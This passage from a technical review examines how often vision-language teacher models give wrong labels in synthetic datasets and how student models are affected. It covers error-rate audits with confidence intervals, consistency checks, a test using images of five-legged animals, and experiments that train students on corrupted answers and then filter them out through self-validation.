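Domain experts wrote the guidelines, but the checkers were probably not specialists, since the cost works out at about $6 an hour. The checkers spent about two minutes on each image. An average image had a four-sentence caption, about two object descriptions and four question-answer pairs, which left around 12 seconds for each sentence, description or pair. Checkers are likely to miss some errors at that speed. Li and colleagues had 2,000 of the images checked again.

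### How much a small sample can show

Even when the definition of an error is clear, a sample gives only a range. Shiono and colleagues found 5 pairs in 100 that disagreed with the image. Write $\hat p$ for the observed error rate, $n$ for the number of pairs checked and $p$ for the true rate in the whole dataset. A common 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, contains every value of $p$ that satisfies

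$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p = 0.05$ and $n = 100$, this holds for every $p$ from 2.2% to 11.2%. At the upper end, a sample of 100 would contain about 11 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so finding only 5 would be unlikely but not extraordinary. At the lower end, it would contain about 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so 5 would be surprisingly many. About 110 to 560 of the 5,000 pairs that Shiono and colleagues created could therefore contradict their image. Finding 50 errors in a sample of 1,000 pairs would narrow the range to 3.8–6.5%.

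The table gives this interval for each audit where it makes sense.

| Audit | Teacher and its input | What people checked | Counted as a fault | Share at fault | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | MedGemma-1.5; diagnostic labels and medical knowledge | 1,200 medical pairs | Failing any of four criteria | 8.3% | 6.9–10.0% |
| Xi and colleagues | As above | As above | Answer doesn't fit the label or medical knowledge | 3.2% | 2.3–4.4% |
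| Tian and colleagues | GPT-5; image | About 5,000 claims on 250 images | Wrong true/false mark | 3.2% | 2.8–3.7% at best |
| Shiono and colleagues | GPT-4V captions, then GPT-4 without the image | 100 pairs on everyday photographs | Disagrees with the image | 5% | 2.2–11.2% |
| Baek and colleagues | GPT-4o; image and transcript | 500 pairs on comics | Rated below fully correct | 20–40% | Unknown |
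| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4V; image and caption | About 12,000 pathology questions | Removed for any reason | About 13% | Not a sample |

The interval for Tian and colleagues assumes that errors on the same image are independent. If, at the other extreme, all twenty claims about each image were right or wrong together, the audit would amount to only 250 independent checks and the interval would widen to between 1.6% and 6.2%.

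Comparisons within an audit are even less reliable. OCT had the highest failure rate in the medical data, at 10.8%, but if the experts checked about 100 OCT pairs, the confidence interval runs from 6% to 18%. That range includes the 6.9% rate for CT, so the difference between the two could be due to chance.

A random sample can also miss a systematic error. If one kind of image makes up 1% of a dataset and the teacher is always wrong about it, 100 randomly chosen pairs have a 37% chance of including none of those images. A team also can't tell from the overall error rate whether the student will average the errors away or learn them, as in the ragged leaves example. A team can learn more from the same amount of checking if it draws a minimum number of pairs from each kind of image, as Xi and colleagues did, and records the kind of question that produced each error.

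### Experts also dispute labels that people checked

An error rate for synthetic labels is easier to interpret alongside the rate for labels that people made or curated. AgroGround's test images, which take their disease and pest names from existing agricultural datasets, provide one comparison. A trained annotator looked for the named target in every image, drew boxes around it and removed any image where they could not verify it.

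Alshehhi and colleagues then gave 300 of the images to a plant pathologist with more than eight years of diagnostic experience. Each image came with the name of one disease or pest. The pathologist judged whether it was visible in the image, without knowing whether the name was the benchmark's label.

| What the pathologist received | Images | Agreed with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| An affected plant with the benchmark's name for it | 159 | 130 (81.8%) |
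| An affected plant with a wrong name | 99 | 81 (81.8%) |
| A healthy plant with the name of a disease or pest | 42 | 38 (90.5%) |

The pathologist agreed on 249 of the 300, or 83%. The 17% disagreement rate is higher than most of the rates for synthetic labels, but this does not show that GPT-5 labels images more accurately than people do. The pathologist had to recognise a disease from a single photograph, which is much harder than confirming that a bus is on a trailer. Some of the 51 disagreements may be the pathologist's errors, and some of the "wrong" names may describe a second problem on the same plant.

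It probably also mattered that the pathologist did not know the benchmark's answer. Someone who checks the teacher's answer for faults may accept a plausible mistake that they would never have made themselves. Two annotators who worked on the same 500 AgroGround images agreed almost perfectly on whether a target was present (kappa 0.981). The pathologist's lower agreement suggests that two checkers can agree and still make the same mistake. The same caution applies to the kappa of 0.85 in the medical audit.

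If one expert disputes 18% of carefully curated disease names, a team labelling tomato diseases can't tell from a single expert's verdicts whether 3% or 6% of its synthetic labels are wrong. If two experts diagnosed the same images independently, before either saw the teacher's answer, the team could at least see how much of the disagreement is between people.

### Which questions go wrong most often

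None of the audits above gives error rates by question type. The best substitute is a test by Li and colleagues, in which GPT-4V answered about 37,000 of VRSBench's human-checked questions from the image alone. When GPT-4V wrote those questions, it had both the image and a list of objects. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference.

| Question type | GPT-4V wrong |
|---|---|
| Number of objects | 54.4% |
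| Direction | 49.3% |
| Size | 45.7% |
| Object category | 33.0% |
| Position | 32.8% |
| Type of scene | 30.2% |
| Shape | 29.2% |
| Colour | 29.0% |
| Reasoning | 27.6% |
| Whether an object is present | 12.4% |
| All questions | 34.4% |

These error rates indicate what a team could expect if it had used GPT-4V on aerial images with no other information. The VRSBench labels should have fewer errors, since the object list and the human check will have removed many such mistakes. Error rates were highest for counting, direction and size. The low error rate for presence may partly reflect how the questions were written. GeoChat, a small model with no training on this dataset, was wrong on only 14% of the presence questions but on 81% of the counting questions, which would make sense if the answer to most presence questions is "yes".

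Teachers of that period were also weak at reading text in images. Baek and colleagues found that without the transcripts, GPT-4o misspelled words it copied from the comics and wrote questions with false content. They did not measure how often this happened, but the transcripts made a large difference in training. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 5.65 out of 10 before training, 5.64 after training on pairs written without transcripts, and 6.68 after training on pairs written with them.

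GPT-4V answered only 49.8% of PathMMU's pathology questions correctly when given the image without its caption, even though it had written most of the questions. Filtering out easily guessed questions will have lowered that score, but the result still suggests that many of the correct labels depended more on the captions than on what GPT-4V could see.

The comics and pathology audits found the most faults, and the audits of GPT-5's simple visual claims and of the pairs about everyday photographs found the fewest. The teacher's input may explain as much of this difference as the subject does. Only 3.2% of the medical pairs failed on factual correctness, despite the difficult field, because experts had already supplied the diagnosis. Newer teachers may also make fewer mistakes. GPT-5, from 2025, is the most recent frontier model in these audits, but its claims were also about things that are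 easy to see. For the tomato team, spot counts and estimates of how much of the leaf the spots cover deserve more suspicion than labels for whether spots are present.

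## Contradictions and repeated mistakes in the teacher's answers

An audit needs people who can compare each answer with its image. An easier check is to look for conflicts among the teacher's answers, like the one about the rings on the tomato leaf, since every conflict means at least one error. The table gives an invented example of each kind of conflict.

| What the team compares | Example | How to measure it |
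|---|---|---|
| The same question asked twice | "How many spots are there?" gets 7, then 9 | Share of questions whose answer changes |
| A question and a paraphrase | "Is there mould on this leaf?" gets yes; "Does this leaf show any mould?" gets no | The same, over several wordings |
| A question and its opposite | "Is the leaf healthy?" and "Is the leaf diseased?" both get yes | Share of pairs that break the rule |
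| Two different questions about one image | One answer calls the whole leaf green; another describes yellow edges | A language model checks each pair for conflict |
| An answer and its explanation | "Three spots on the left and two on the right, so six" | A judge checks each step, and whether the answer follows |

Differences between repeated answers give a lower limit on the error rate. If the teacher answers every question twice and the two answers differ on 10% of questions, at least 5% of its answers are wrong. With yes/no questions and independent errors at rate $e$, two answers differ with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is 18% at $e = 0.1$. The true error rate can be far higher than the lower limit. On the ragged leaves, where the teacher wrongly reports an insect 80% of the time, two answers would differ only 32% of the time, and if it reported one every time, they would never differ,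 though all its answers would be wrong.

### How often the answers change

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, measure consistency by collecting a model's answers to several versions of one question and computing their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of versions that got answer $a$. If four of five wordings get "yes" and one gets "no", $H$ is 0.50. If all five get the same answer it is zero, and the question counts as stable.

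They also tested changes to the image, such as shifting it sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of 560 photographs and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 17%. A single shift changed about 8% of answers. Both models are now old. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) sent seven models from 2026 some images of printed five-character codes a second time. Depending on the model and setting, 84% to 100% of the second readings matched the first.

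Most of the measurements on reworded image questions come from open models:

- Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 67% of questions were stable when they reworded them for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.
- Three open models gave the same answer to all eight wordings of a simple colour question 82% of the time on average, according to *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026).
- MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, switched between yes and no on 14.6% of reworded chest X-ray questions in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026).
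- Four pathology systems changed 8% to 23% of their answers in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), yet their accuracy stayed about the same. Roughly as many answers must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so a benchmark score would have hidden the problem.

Opposite questions seem to be harder than paraphrases. When *Arbitration Failure* replaced a question about which object is larger with "Which is smaller?", agreement fell to 48–54%, about chance level.

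### Explanations that don't support the answer

Many datasets train the student on the teacher's explanation as well as its answer, so a conflict between them matters even when the answer is right. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, asked vision models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs that contained several possible cars. A good answer would list the colours or ask which car the question meant. Even when told to list the candidates before answering, GPT-5.4-mini gave a single answer 55% of the time and Mistral-Small-3.2 did so 85% of the time, often after listing several candidates. Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only 10% of the time.

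A model can also reach a correct answer through a description that doesn't match the picture. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a judge model that splits each explanation into steps, marks the ones that describe the image, and checks only those against it. On 300 samples, the paper's best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, correlated well with people on which steps described the image (0.93) but less well on whether the descriptions were true (0.69), which is what a dataset builder needs to know.

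An explanation can also be fully consistent with a wrong answer. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that settle on an answer early and rarely change it, so later steps mostly reinforce it. Some of the resulting explanations are coherent but wrong, and a check for contradictions would miss them.

### What agreement is worth

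Answers that stay the same when the question or image is altered are right more often than answers that change. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' main test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 79% of all questions, on 85% of those where rewording didn't change its answer, and on 91% of those where translation and changes to the image didn't change it either. But only 43% of questions met all of these conditions, and 9% of the answers to them were still wrong.

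The best measurement on newer frontier models uses text alone. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams, and varied each question in up to ten ways, including repetition, paraphrase and negation. Each of the study's 23,170 observations compares the answer to a question with the answers to three variants of it.

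| Consistency of the answers | Observations | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High (0.8 or more) | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Low | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 8.7% |

An inconsistent answer had about eight times the odds of being wrong, so inconsistency is a useful warning. But 60% of the wrong answers were in the high-consistency group, because that group is so large. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, so asking more often would not have exposed the error.

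Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out when a teacher's agreement across repeated samples proves its answer correct. Suppose a teacher's wrong answers to a question are spread evenly over three options. Each wrong option then gets at most a third of all the answers, so any answer given more than a third of the time must be right. In general, if the most common wrong answer makes up at most a share $s$ of the wrong answers, agreement above $s$ proves that the most common answer overall is correct, given enough samples. If all the wrong answers are the same, $s$ is 1 and no level of agreement can prove the answer correct. On chart questions where the most common answer was wrong, the typical $s$ for three open models was between 0.67 and 0.75. A team can't calculate $s$ for its own questions without knowing the correct answers.

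A model can give consistent answers because it ignores the image. *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of reworded chest X-ray questions, found that answers can stay mostly the same across rewordings when models are given only the text. The researchers who tested MedGemma-4B also trained it for consistency alone, and it learned to give the same answer to every question.

### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of models being consistently wrong about images. They used one model to list 100 well-known animals and another to draw each animal from the side and add a leg. After rejecting poor images by hand, they had 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, each at three resolutions. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, and added optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the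 pattern. The full set has 1,392 images.

Vo and colleagues tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For the animals, they asked "How many legs does this animal have?", then "Count the legs of this animal", and finally a yes/no question such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" They asked similar questions about the other subjects.

| Questions | Correct on normal images | Correct on altered images |
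|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 100% | 2.1% |
| Main questions, all seven subjects | 100% | 17.1% |
| Yes/no check, all seven subjects | 100% | 25.1% |

The 17.1% average includes optical illusions, where each question has two possible answers and the models were right about half the time. Without them, the average is 11.4%. Across all subjects, 75.7% of answers matched what is normally true, such as four legs for a puma. Repeating the experiment five times changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

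A team that asked twice, rewording the question the second time, and then added a yes/no check would therefore probably have got "four", "four" and "yes" for most five-legged animals. The yes/no question is a little unfair, since it can be read as asking about pumas in general, which have four legs. "Count the legs" leaves much less room for that reading.

These numbers cover images where the usual answer is wrong, so they don't estimate how often a teacher errs on ordinary photographs, where that answer is usually right. The five models date from 2025 or earlier, though Vo and colleagues report similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

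The main problem seems to arise after the image is encoded. A simple classifier that used only the output of image encoders counted the legs correctly 95% of the time, so the information that a language model receives included the extra leg. Removing the background raised the five models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, perhaps because it made the subject less familiar. Writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, and telling the models to rely only on the image barely helped.

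The effect of the name is a concern for the many specialist projects that put a disease label in the prompt. The label prevents a wrong diagnosis, but it may also lead the teacher to describe textbook symptoms that the image doesn't show. For example, a teacher given the label "early blight" could report concentric rings on a leaf that has none. If it did this on every such leaf, more data wouldn't average out the error.

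### Tests where the right answer should change

Rewording the question can't expose a mistake that doesn't depend on the wording. A better test changes the image so that the correct answer changes in a known way. In a second paper, *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026), Khanbayov and Kurban do this with charts, which a program can redraw from altered data.

Suppose a model reads every bar five units too high. It reads a bar of 10 as 15, whatever the colours or font. If the program doubles the data, the bar becomes 20 and the model reads 25 instead of 30, which is twice its first answer. The mismatch reveals the error even if nobody knows the true value. A model that reads every bar 50% too high would pass this test, because its answer goes from 15 to 30. Adding 4 to the data reveals this error, because the bar becomes 14 and the model reads 21 instead of 19.

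Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave stable but wrong answers to 97 of 900 chart questions. The edits flagged 54% of those wrong answers and 14% of the correct ones. In a small trial on real charts with doubled data, GPT-4o's answers failed to change as they should have in 47.5% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 22%.

Fewer edits of this kind are possible with leaf photographs. A team could mirror a picture and check that "left" becomes "right" in the answer, but a teacher that reports caterpillars wherever a leaf has ragged holes would report them in the mirror image too.

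### Details that disappear before the model sees them

Some repeated mistakes start before the image reaches the model. Claude's service shrinks a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph to 2,212 by 1,659. Rings four pixels apart in a tomato leaf's spots would end up about two pixels apart and could easily blur into an even brown. Gemini's default setting turns any image into at most 1,120 tokens. OpenAI's default keeps the full size but rejects very large images.

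Vohra and Xu tested how image width affects the size of text Claude Sonnet 5.5 can read, using printed codes on plain backgrounds. The model needed capitals 4.2 pixels high to read half the codes in an image 1,024 pixels wide, and capitals 12 pixels high in an image 8,000 pixels wide.

They then asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. Cutting each photograph into up to nine overlapping tiles and sending them with an overview raised Sonnet's accuracy from 72.4% to 83.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 68.1% to 80.5%. Shrinking can't explain all of the improvement, since tiles also added 5.3 points for Sonnet on the photographs it received at full size. This is probably because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph.

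### Guessing instead of declining

All 601 questions included the option "The image does not show enough detail to tell." The next table covers the questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph, where the detail had most likely been lost. An answer counts as confident if the model gave it a confidence of at least 70 out of 100.

| Model | Couldn't tell | Wrong, less confident | Wrong and confident |
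|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

All four models guessed about half the time, even though they could decline to answer. Claude's stated confidence was a useful warning of this, but Gemini's was not. Some of the cases where a model was wrong with the whole photograph and right with tiles are luck, since the reverse happened on 8 to 37 questions per model. The models ran at a low reasoning level, and more reasoning might change the rates.

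The form of the question seems to matter a great deal. When the printed codes were far too small to read, the same models almost never claimed to have read them. Vohra and Xu suggest that multiple-choice options always offer a plausible guess, whereas a code must be exactly right. Dai and colleagues' ambiguous questions gave no option to decline. Without special instructions, all five of their models gave a single answer at least 95.8% of the time on the main set of photographs, and between 78% and 100% of the time on a smaller second set. Some dataset builders use a prompt that demands one of four letters for every image, which probably encourages the same behaviour.

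Having the teacher reason before it answers doesn't make its confidence more trustworthy. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that vision-language models are more accurate when they write out their reasoning, but they also give their answers a higher probability, whether right or wrong. The model has usually reached a conclusion in its reasoning before the answer begins, so the answer's tokens are easy to predict. In those tests, agreement between repeated answers remained a useful sign of correctness, and reasoning often made it a better one.

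## Experiments that train on answers known to be wrong

To measure how label errors affect a student model, researchers need to know which answers in its training data are wrong. The easiest way to ensure this is to start with correct answers and deliberately replace some with wrong ones.

In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew 100,000 examples from the training data of LLaVA-1.5, a successor to LLaVA, and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a chosen share of them. They prompted GPT-4o to make each answer wrong in a way that a reader could detect only by looking at the image. For example, it changed "lobster sandwich" to "turkey sandwich", "broccoli" to "lettuce", and "No" to "Yes". Gou and colleagues then trained LLaVA-style students on the mix, using language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and averaged their scores on 11 benchmarks.

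### What each share of wrong answers costs

With 60% of the answers wrong, the average score of the student built on Llama-3.1-8B fell 22.6 points, from 61.7 to 39.1. Little of this drop came from having fewer correct answers, since a student trained on only the 40,000 correct examples scored 59.3. Deleting the 60,000 wrong answers would therefore have lowered the score by only 2.4 points.

The audits described earlier mostly found faults in 3% to 20% of items, so smaller shares of wrong answers matter more in practice. Gou and colleagues tested smaller shares on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, starting from its weights before instruction tuning. The table gives the average benchmark score and two of the scores included in it, from POPE, which asks yes/no questions about objects, and MMBench, which is multiple choice.

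| Share of answers wrong | Average of 11 benchmarks | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 86.2 | 59.9 |
| 10% | 64.6 | 86.5 | 56.9 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 83.9 | 48.0 |
| 40% | 58.6 | 74.9 | 42.3 |
| 50% | 51.1 | 53.8 | 24.7 |

The POPE scores look much like what the theory of random errors predicts for yes/no questions. The score barely changes when up to 30% of the labels are wrong, drops at 40%, and drops much further at 50%, where the labels contain no information about the answer.

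Theory doesn't explain the MMBench results so easily. With four options, the correct letter should remain the most common label well past 50% corruption, yet the score falls steadily from the start. One possible reason is that only one of the training datasets is multiple choice, so the student has few such examples to average over. The model must matter too, because the Llama student lost much less on the same test at 50% corruption, falling from 66.9 to 63.8. A team that looked only at the average score would conclude that making 10% of the answers wrong did no harm, and miss the three-point loss on MMBench.

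Raising the share of wrong answers from zero to 50% lowered the Llama student's score by about 12.5 points on average, and raising it to 60% lowered the score by another 10. This is also consistent with performance dropping sharply once about half the answers are wrong, at least on the many benchmark questions with a yes/no answer.

### Damage that stays with the task

In another test, Gou and colleagues sorted the training data by how the instruction tells the student to answer: with a single word or phrase, with the letter of an option, or in no set format, as in a conversation. They then corrupted answers in all but one group, leaving a different group intact each time, with 60% of the data wrong overall.

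The student did about as well on the spared type as a student trained only on correct answers. Training on wrong one-word answers about photographs had little effect on its multiple-choice answers about similar photographs. Gou and colleagues infer that the student still understands the images and has mainly learned to answer wrongly when the prompt asks for a particular format.

This result is encouraging for a team with one bad batch of data, but it depends on the student being able to distinguish that batch from the rest. In this experiment, the format instruction made that possible. A teacher's own errors are more likely to depend on the subject, such as leaves with ragged holes, than on the format. If the same pattern holds, the student would learn those errors thoroughly but make them mostly on ragged leaves.

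### Switching off the weights behind the errors

Gou and colleagues looked for the damage inside the network as well. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they computed an importance score on a set of examples,

$$I_{ij} = \text{average of } \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|,$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss on one example. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02, for instance, scores 0.01.

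They calculated the scores twice, once on 1,000 wrong answers with the student trained on 60% wrong data, and once on 1,000 correct answers with a student trained only on correct data. In each row of a weight matrix, they selected the 20% of weights that mattered most for the wrong answers, then excluded any that were also in the top 22% for the correct answers. The remaining weights made up 1.39% of the student's parameters. Setting them to zero raised the average score from 39.1 to 57.1, close to the 59.3 of the student trained on only the 40,000 correct examples. Zeroing fewer parameters helped less, giving an average score of 51.4 at 0.84% and 55.2 at 1.16%.

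Deleting weights adds no training examples, so the student must have kept most of its ability to answer. This is stronger evidence than a recovery after more training, because that training could have taught the ability again. The method is of little use as a repair, though. It requires 2,000 answers already known to be right or wrong and a second student trained on clean data, and a team with that second student could use it instead. Gou and colleagues also increased the cutoffs until the scores improved markedly, so the figure of 57.1 may be slightly too high.

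### Recovery with clean data

The practical way to repair the damage is to train the student further on correct examples. In an earlier version of the paper, Gou and colleagues did this with the damaged Llama students. As few as 20,000 correct examples improved every student, whatever share of wrong answers it was first trained on, and with more examples the scores soon approached the clean student's. But checking 20,000 answers by hand would take about 670 hours at two minutes each.

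Gou and colleagues therefore used the damaged student itself to choose the examples, a method they call self-validation. They gave it the image, the question and the answer from the training set, followed by "Is the response correct? Answer yes or no". The score is the perplexity of the word "No", which for a single token is one divided by its probability, so a probability of 0.05 gives a score of 20. They then trained the student further on the 30,000 answers with the highest scores.

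They compare this with an older filter, which keeps the answers on which the student's loss is lowest. That filter works well if the student has never trained on wrong answers. Training on wrong answers lowers the student's loss on them too, so loss no longer distinguishes them from correct ones. The yes/no question avoids some of this problem because the spoiled data contained no questions in that format.

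| Student | Writer of the wrong answers | All correct | Half wrong | After loss filter | After self-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GPT-4o | 45.8 | 36.0 | 39.3 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4o | 55.8 | 43.7 | 46.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.8 | 36.0 | 47.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | 59.8 | 45.6 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 61.7 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 60.2 |
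| Qwen2-VL-2B | GPT-4o | 64.7 | 51.1 | 54.0 | 60.8 |

When Gemini wrote the errors, about 18% of the answers that the 3-billion-parameter student kept were still wrong (the filter's residual error rate). Even so, the student finished within a point of the one trained on clean answers. This is plausible, since random errors in 10% or 20% of the answers lowered scores only slightly in the earlier table.

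Self-validation is weakest in small models. The 0.5-billion-parameter student regained only about two-thirds of the performance it had lost. It recovered when Gou and colleagues gave it answers known to be correct, so it could still learn from good data but was poor at identifying it. Qwen2-VL-2B regained about 71% of the performance it had lost, and its MMBench score reached only 40.5, against 59.9 for the version trained on clean data. Gou and colleagues say that self-validation appears only in larger models.

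At 20% corruption, the simpler loss filter did about as well as self-validation in the larger students, so a team with a typical error rate may gain little from self-validation.

Gou and colleagues also tried generalised cross-entropy, a loss function that reduces the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability. It replaces $-\log p$ with $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the student's probability for the label, and so multiplies the label's pull by $p^q$. With $q = 0.5$, the pull of the false "No" about the tomato leaf's rings falls from 0.90 to 0.28. This loss raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 43.7 to 51.1, but the Llama student's only from 49.1 to 51.0. Three methods that drop high-loss examples during training gave the Llama student a slightly lower score than training with no correction.

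### Why a damaged student can be a better judge

Oddly, students trained on some wrong answers were better at spotting wrong answers than students trained on none. Gou and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If a share $c$ of all answers is wrong, the probability that a given answer $y$ is correct is

$$1 - c\,\frac{p(y \mid \text{wrong})}{p(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of that answer appearing in the dataset and $p(y \mid \text{wrong})$ is its probability among wrong answers. To estimate the second quantity, they prompted the student to give an incorrect answer. Its probability of producing the planted answers this way rose sharply after training on data with only 10% wrong answers. Its ordinary probability of giving them rose much less. With $c = 0.5$, a planted answer that has a probability of 0.5 under the "incorrect" prompt and 0.4 otherwise would have a 37.5% chance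 of being correct.

The student seems to have learned what GPT-4o's deliberate mistakes look like. It is less clear that this would help with a teacher's unintended mistakes, which the same model writes in the same style as its correct answers. The formula also assumes that every question is equally likely to have a wrong answer, which is true when researchers choose the examples at random but not when a teacher's errors are systematic.

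### Wrong captions and long answers

An older experiment suggested that long answers are more fragile than short ones. In *The Effect of Data Corruption on Multimodal Long Form Responses*, Kaplan, Roger and colleagues (2024) took 213,000 detailed image captions, masked each word with a probability of one half, and had Gemini fill the gaps without seeing the image. The resulting mistakes resemble those of a text-only teacher. In one caption, a woman using a laptop in a wheat field was instead reading a book, and her black headband was white.

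Kaplan and colleagues used a student that combined an image encoder with a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral. They trained it first on 1.23 million other examples, including many short question-answer pairs, and then on the captions, some of them corrupted. They found that corrupting a small portion of the captions made the student's long descriptions significantly worse but had relatively little effect on its performance on short-answer and multiple-choice tasks.

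All the wrong text was in long captions, so the experiment doesn't show that long answers are more fragile in themselves. The damage may just have stayed with the task that had the bad data, a pattern Gou and colleagues later found. A corrupted caption also contains several false details, compared with one in a corrupted short answer, so the same share of bad examples means many more false claims.

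### Wrong reasoning that teaches almost as well

The strongest evidence that correctness matters little comes from experiments on text. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, studied student models that learn to write long step-by-step solutions. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. A program compared the final answers with the known ones and sorted the solutions into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect. Yu and colleagues then trained one copy of each student on only the correct solutions and another on only the incorrect ones.

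| Student | Before training | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

The scores are average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. Across these students and two loss functions, training on incorrect solutions kept 94.7% of the gain. Llama kept the least under the standard loss, about 79%. The result also held on tests of science, general knowledge and programming, and with Gemma3-12B, a larger teacher from another family. Adding incorrect solutions helped when correct ones were scarce. A student trained on 512 correct solutions scored 20.4, and adding five times as many incorrect ones raised that to 26.4.

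These are a teacher's natural errors, which makes the experiment more realistic in one respect than the one with GPT-4o's planted answers. But most of the working in a wrong solution is correct. In one example, the teacher has to multiply a long chain of fractions in which nearly everything cancels. It cancels the terms properly but starts counting at 2 instead of 1, and gets 503/2 instead of 502. The solutions averaged about 1,300 tokens, and the student learns from every token, so one slip may make the final answer wrong while leaving hundreds of tokens of sound working. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect solutions were nearly correct, and that their result applies more to local slips than to reasoning that fails completely.

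The students also seem to have learned a way of working more than facts. Yu and colleagues trained two larger students only on problems that they could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. The gains were close to those from 3,000 random problems, even though the students had little new to learn from the answers. Students trained on wrong solutions also got better at the problems they had trained on, so they hadn't simply memorised the wrong results.

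A student vision model for tomato growers needs to learn both procedures and facts. It might learn to describe the spots before naming the disease from reports that contain a few mistakes. But it can't learn which fungicide works from a report that gets this wrong. It also can't learn that the spots have rings from an incorrect "No", because a one-word answer includes no correct reasoning to learn from.

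### How planted errors differ from a teacher's own

Gou and colleagues ran one visual test with unintentional errors. They trained a weak vision-language model on only 20,000 examples, had it answer the questions in the full set of 100,000, and used its answers for half of the training data. The next table compares how these errors and GPT-4o's deliberate errors affected the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

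| Test | All correct | Half deliberately wrong | Half from the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (yes/no) | 84.8 | 26.3 | 72.2 |
| GQA (short answers) | 56.9 | 38.7 | 43.6 |
| MMBench (multiple choice) | 70.2 | 64.8 | 51.1 |
| LLaVA-Wild (open-ended) | 65.0 | 55.2 | 33.4 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 59.8 | 45.6 | 47.8 |

The averages are similar, but the losses fall on different question types. Deliberate errors hurt performance on yes/no questions most, presumably because GPT-4o reversed every answer it rewrote, while the weak model would have got many of them right. The weak model's answers did far more harm to open-ended responses and multiple choice. An experiment with deliberate errors can therefore be a poor guide to which skills a real teacher's errors will damage.

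Some of the weak model's answers must have been correct, so the error rate in that half of the data was below 100%. Each of its errors may therefore have done more damage than each of GPT-4o's. The weak model's answers may also have been shorter or clumsier than the originals, which would lower the open-ended score even if they contained no false statements.

Self-validation brought this student's score back up to 57.2, while the loss filter brought it up only to 48.4. Gou and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings also apply to natural errors. The evidence is weaker than it seems because they counted every answer from the weak model as corrupted, including the correct ones. The student may have succeeded partly by distinguishing the weak model's writing style from that of the original answers, which would not be possible if all the labels came from one teacher.

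The comics experiment by Baek and colleagues used errors that a frontier teacher made itself. Only the question-answer pairs written with transcripts improved the student. The pairs written without transcripts also had questions about different things, so wrong answers may not explain the whole difference in results.

Self-validation also relies on what the student knew before it saw the bad labels. Earlier training teaches it plenty about giraffes and sandwiches but may teach it very little about leaf diseases. Even far stronger models repeat some mistakes when asked a direct yes/no question, as Vo and colleagues found with images of five-legged animals.

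Where the errors fall probably matters most. Gou and colleagues chose at random which answers to corrupt, so the small average loss with 10% of answers corrupted is a poor guide to what happens when a teacher's errors recur on one kind of image.

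## What the small model picks up from its teacher

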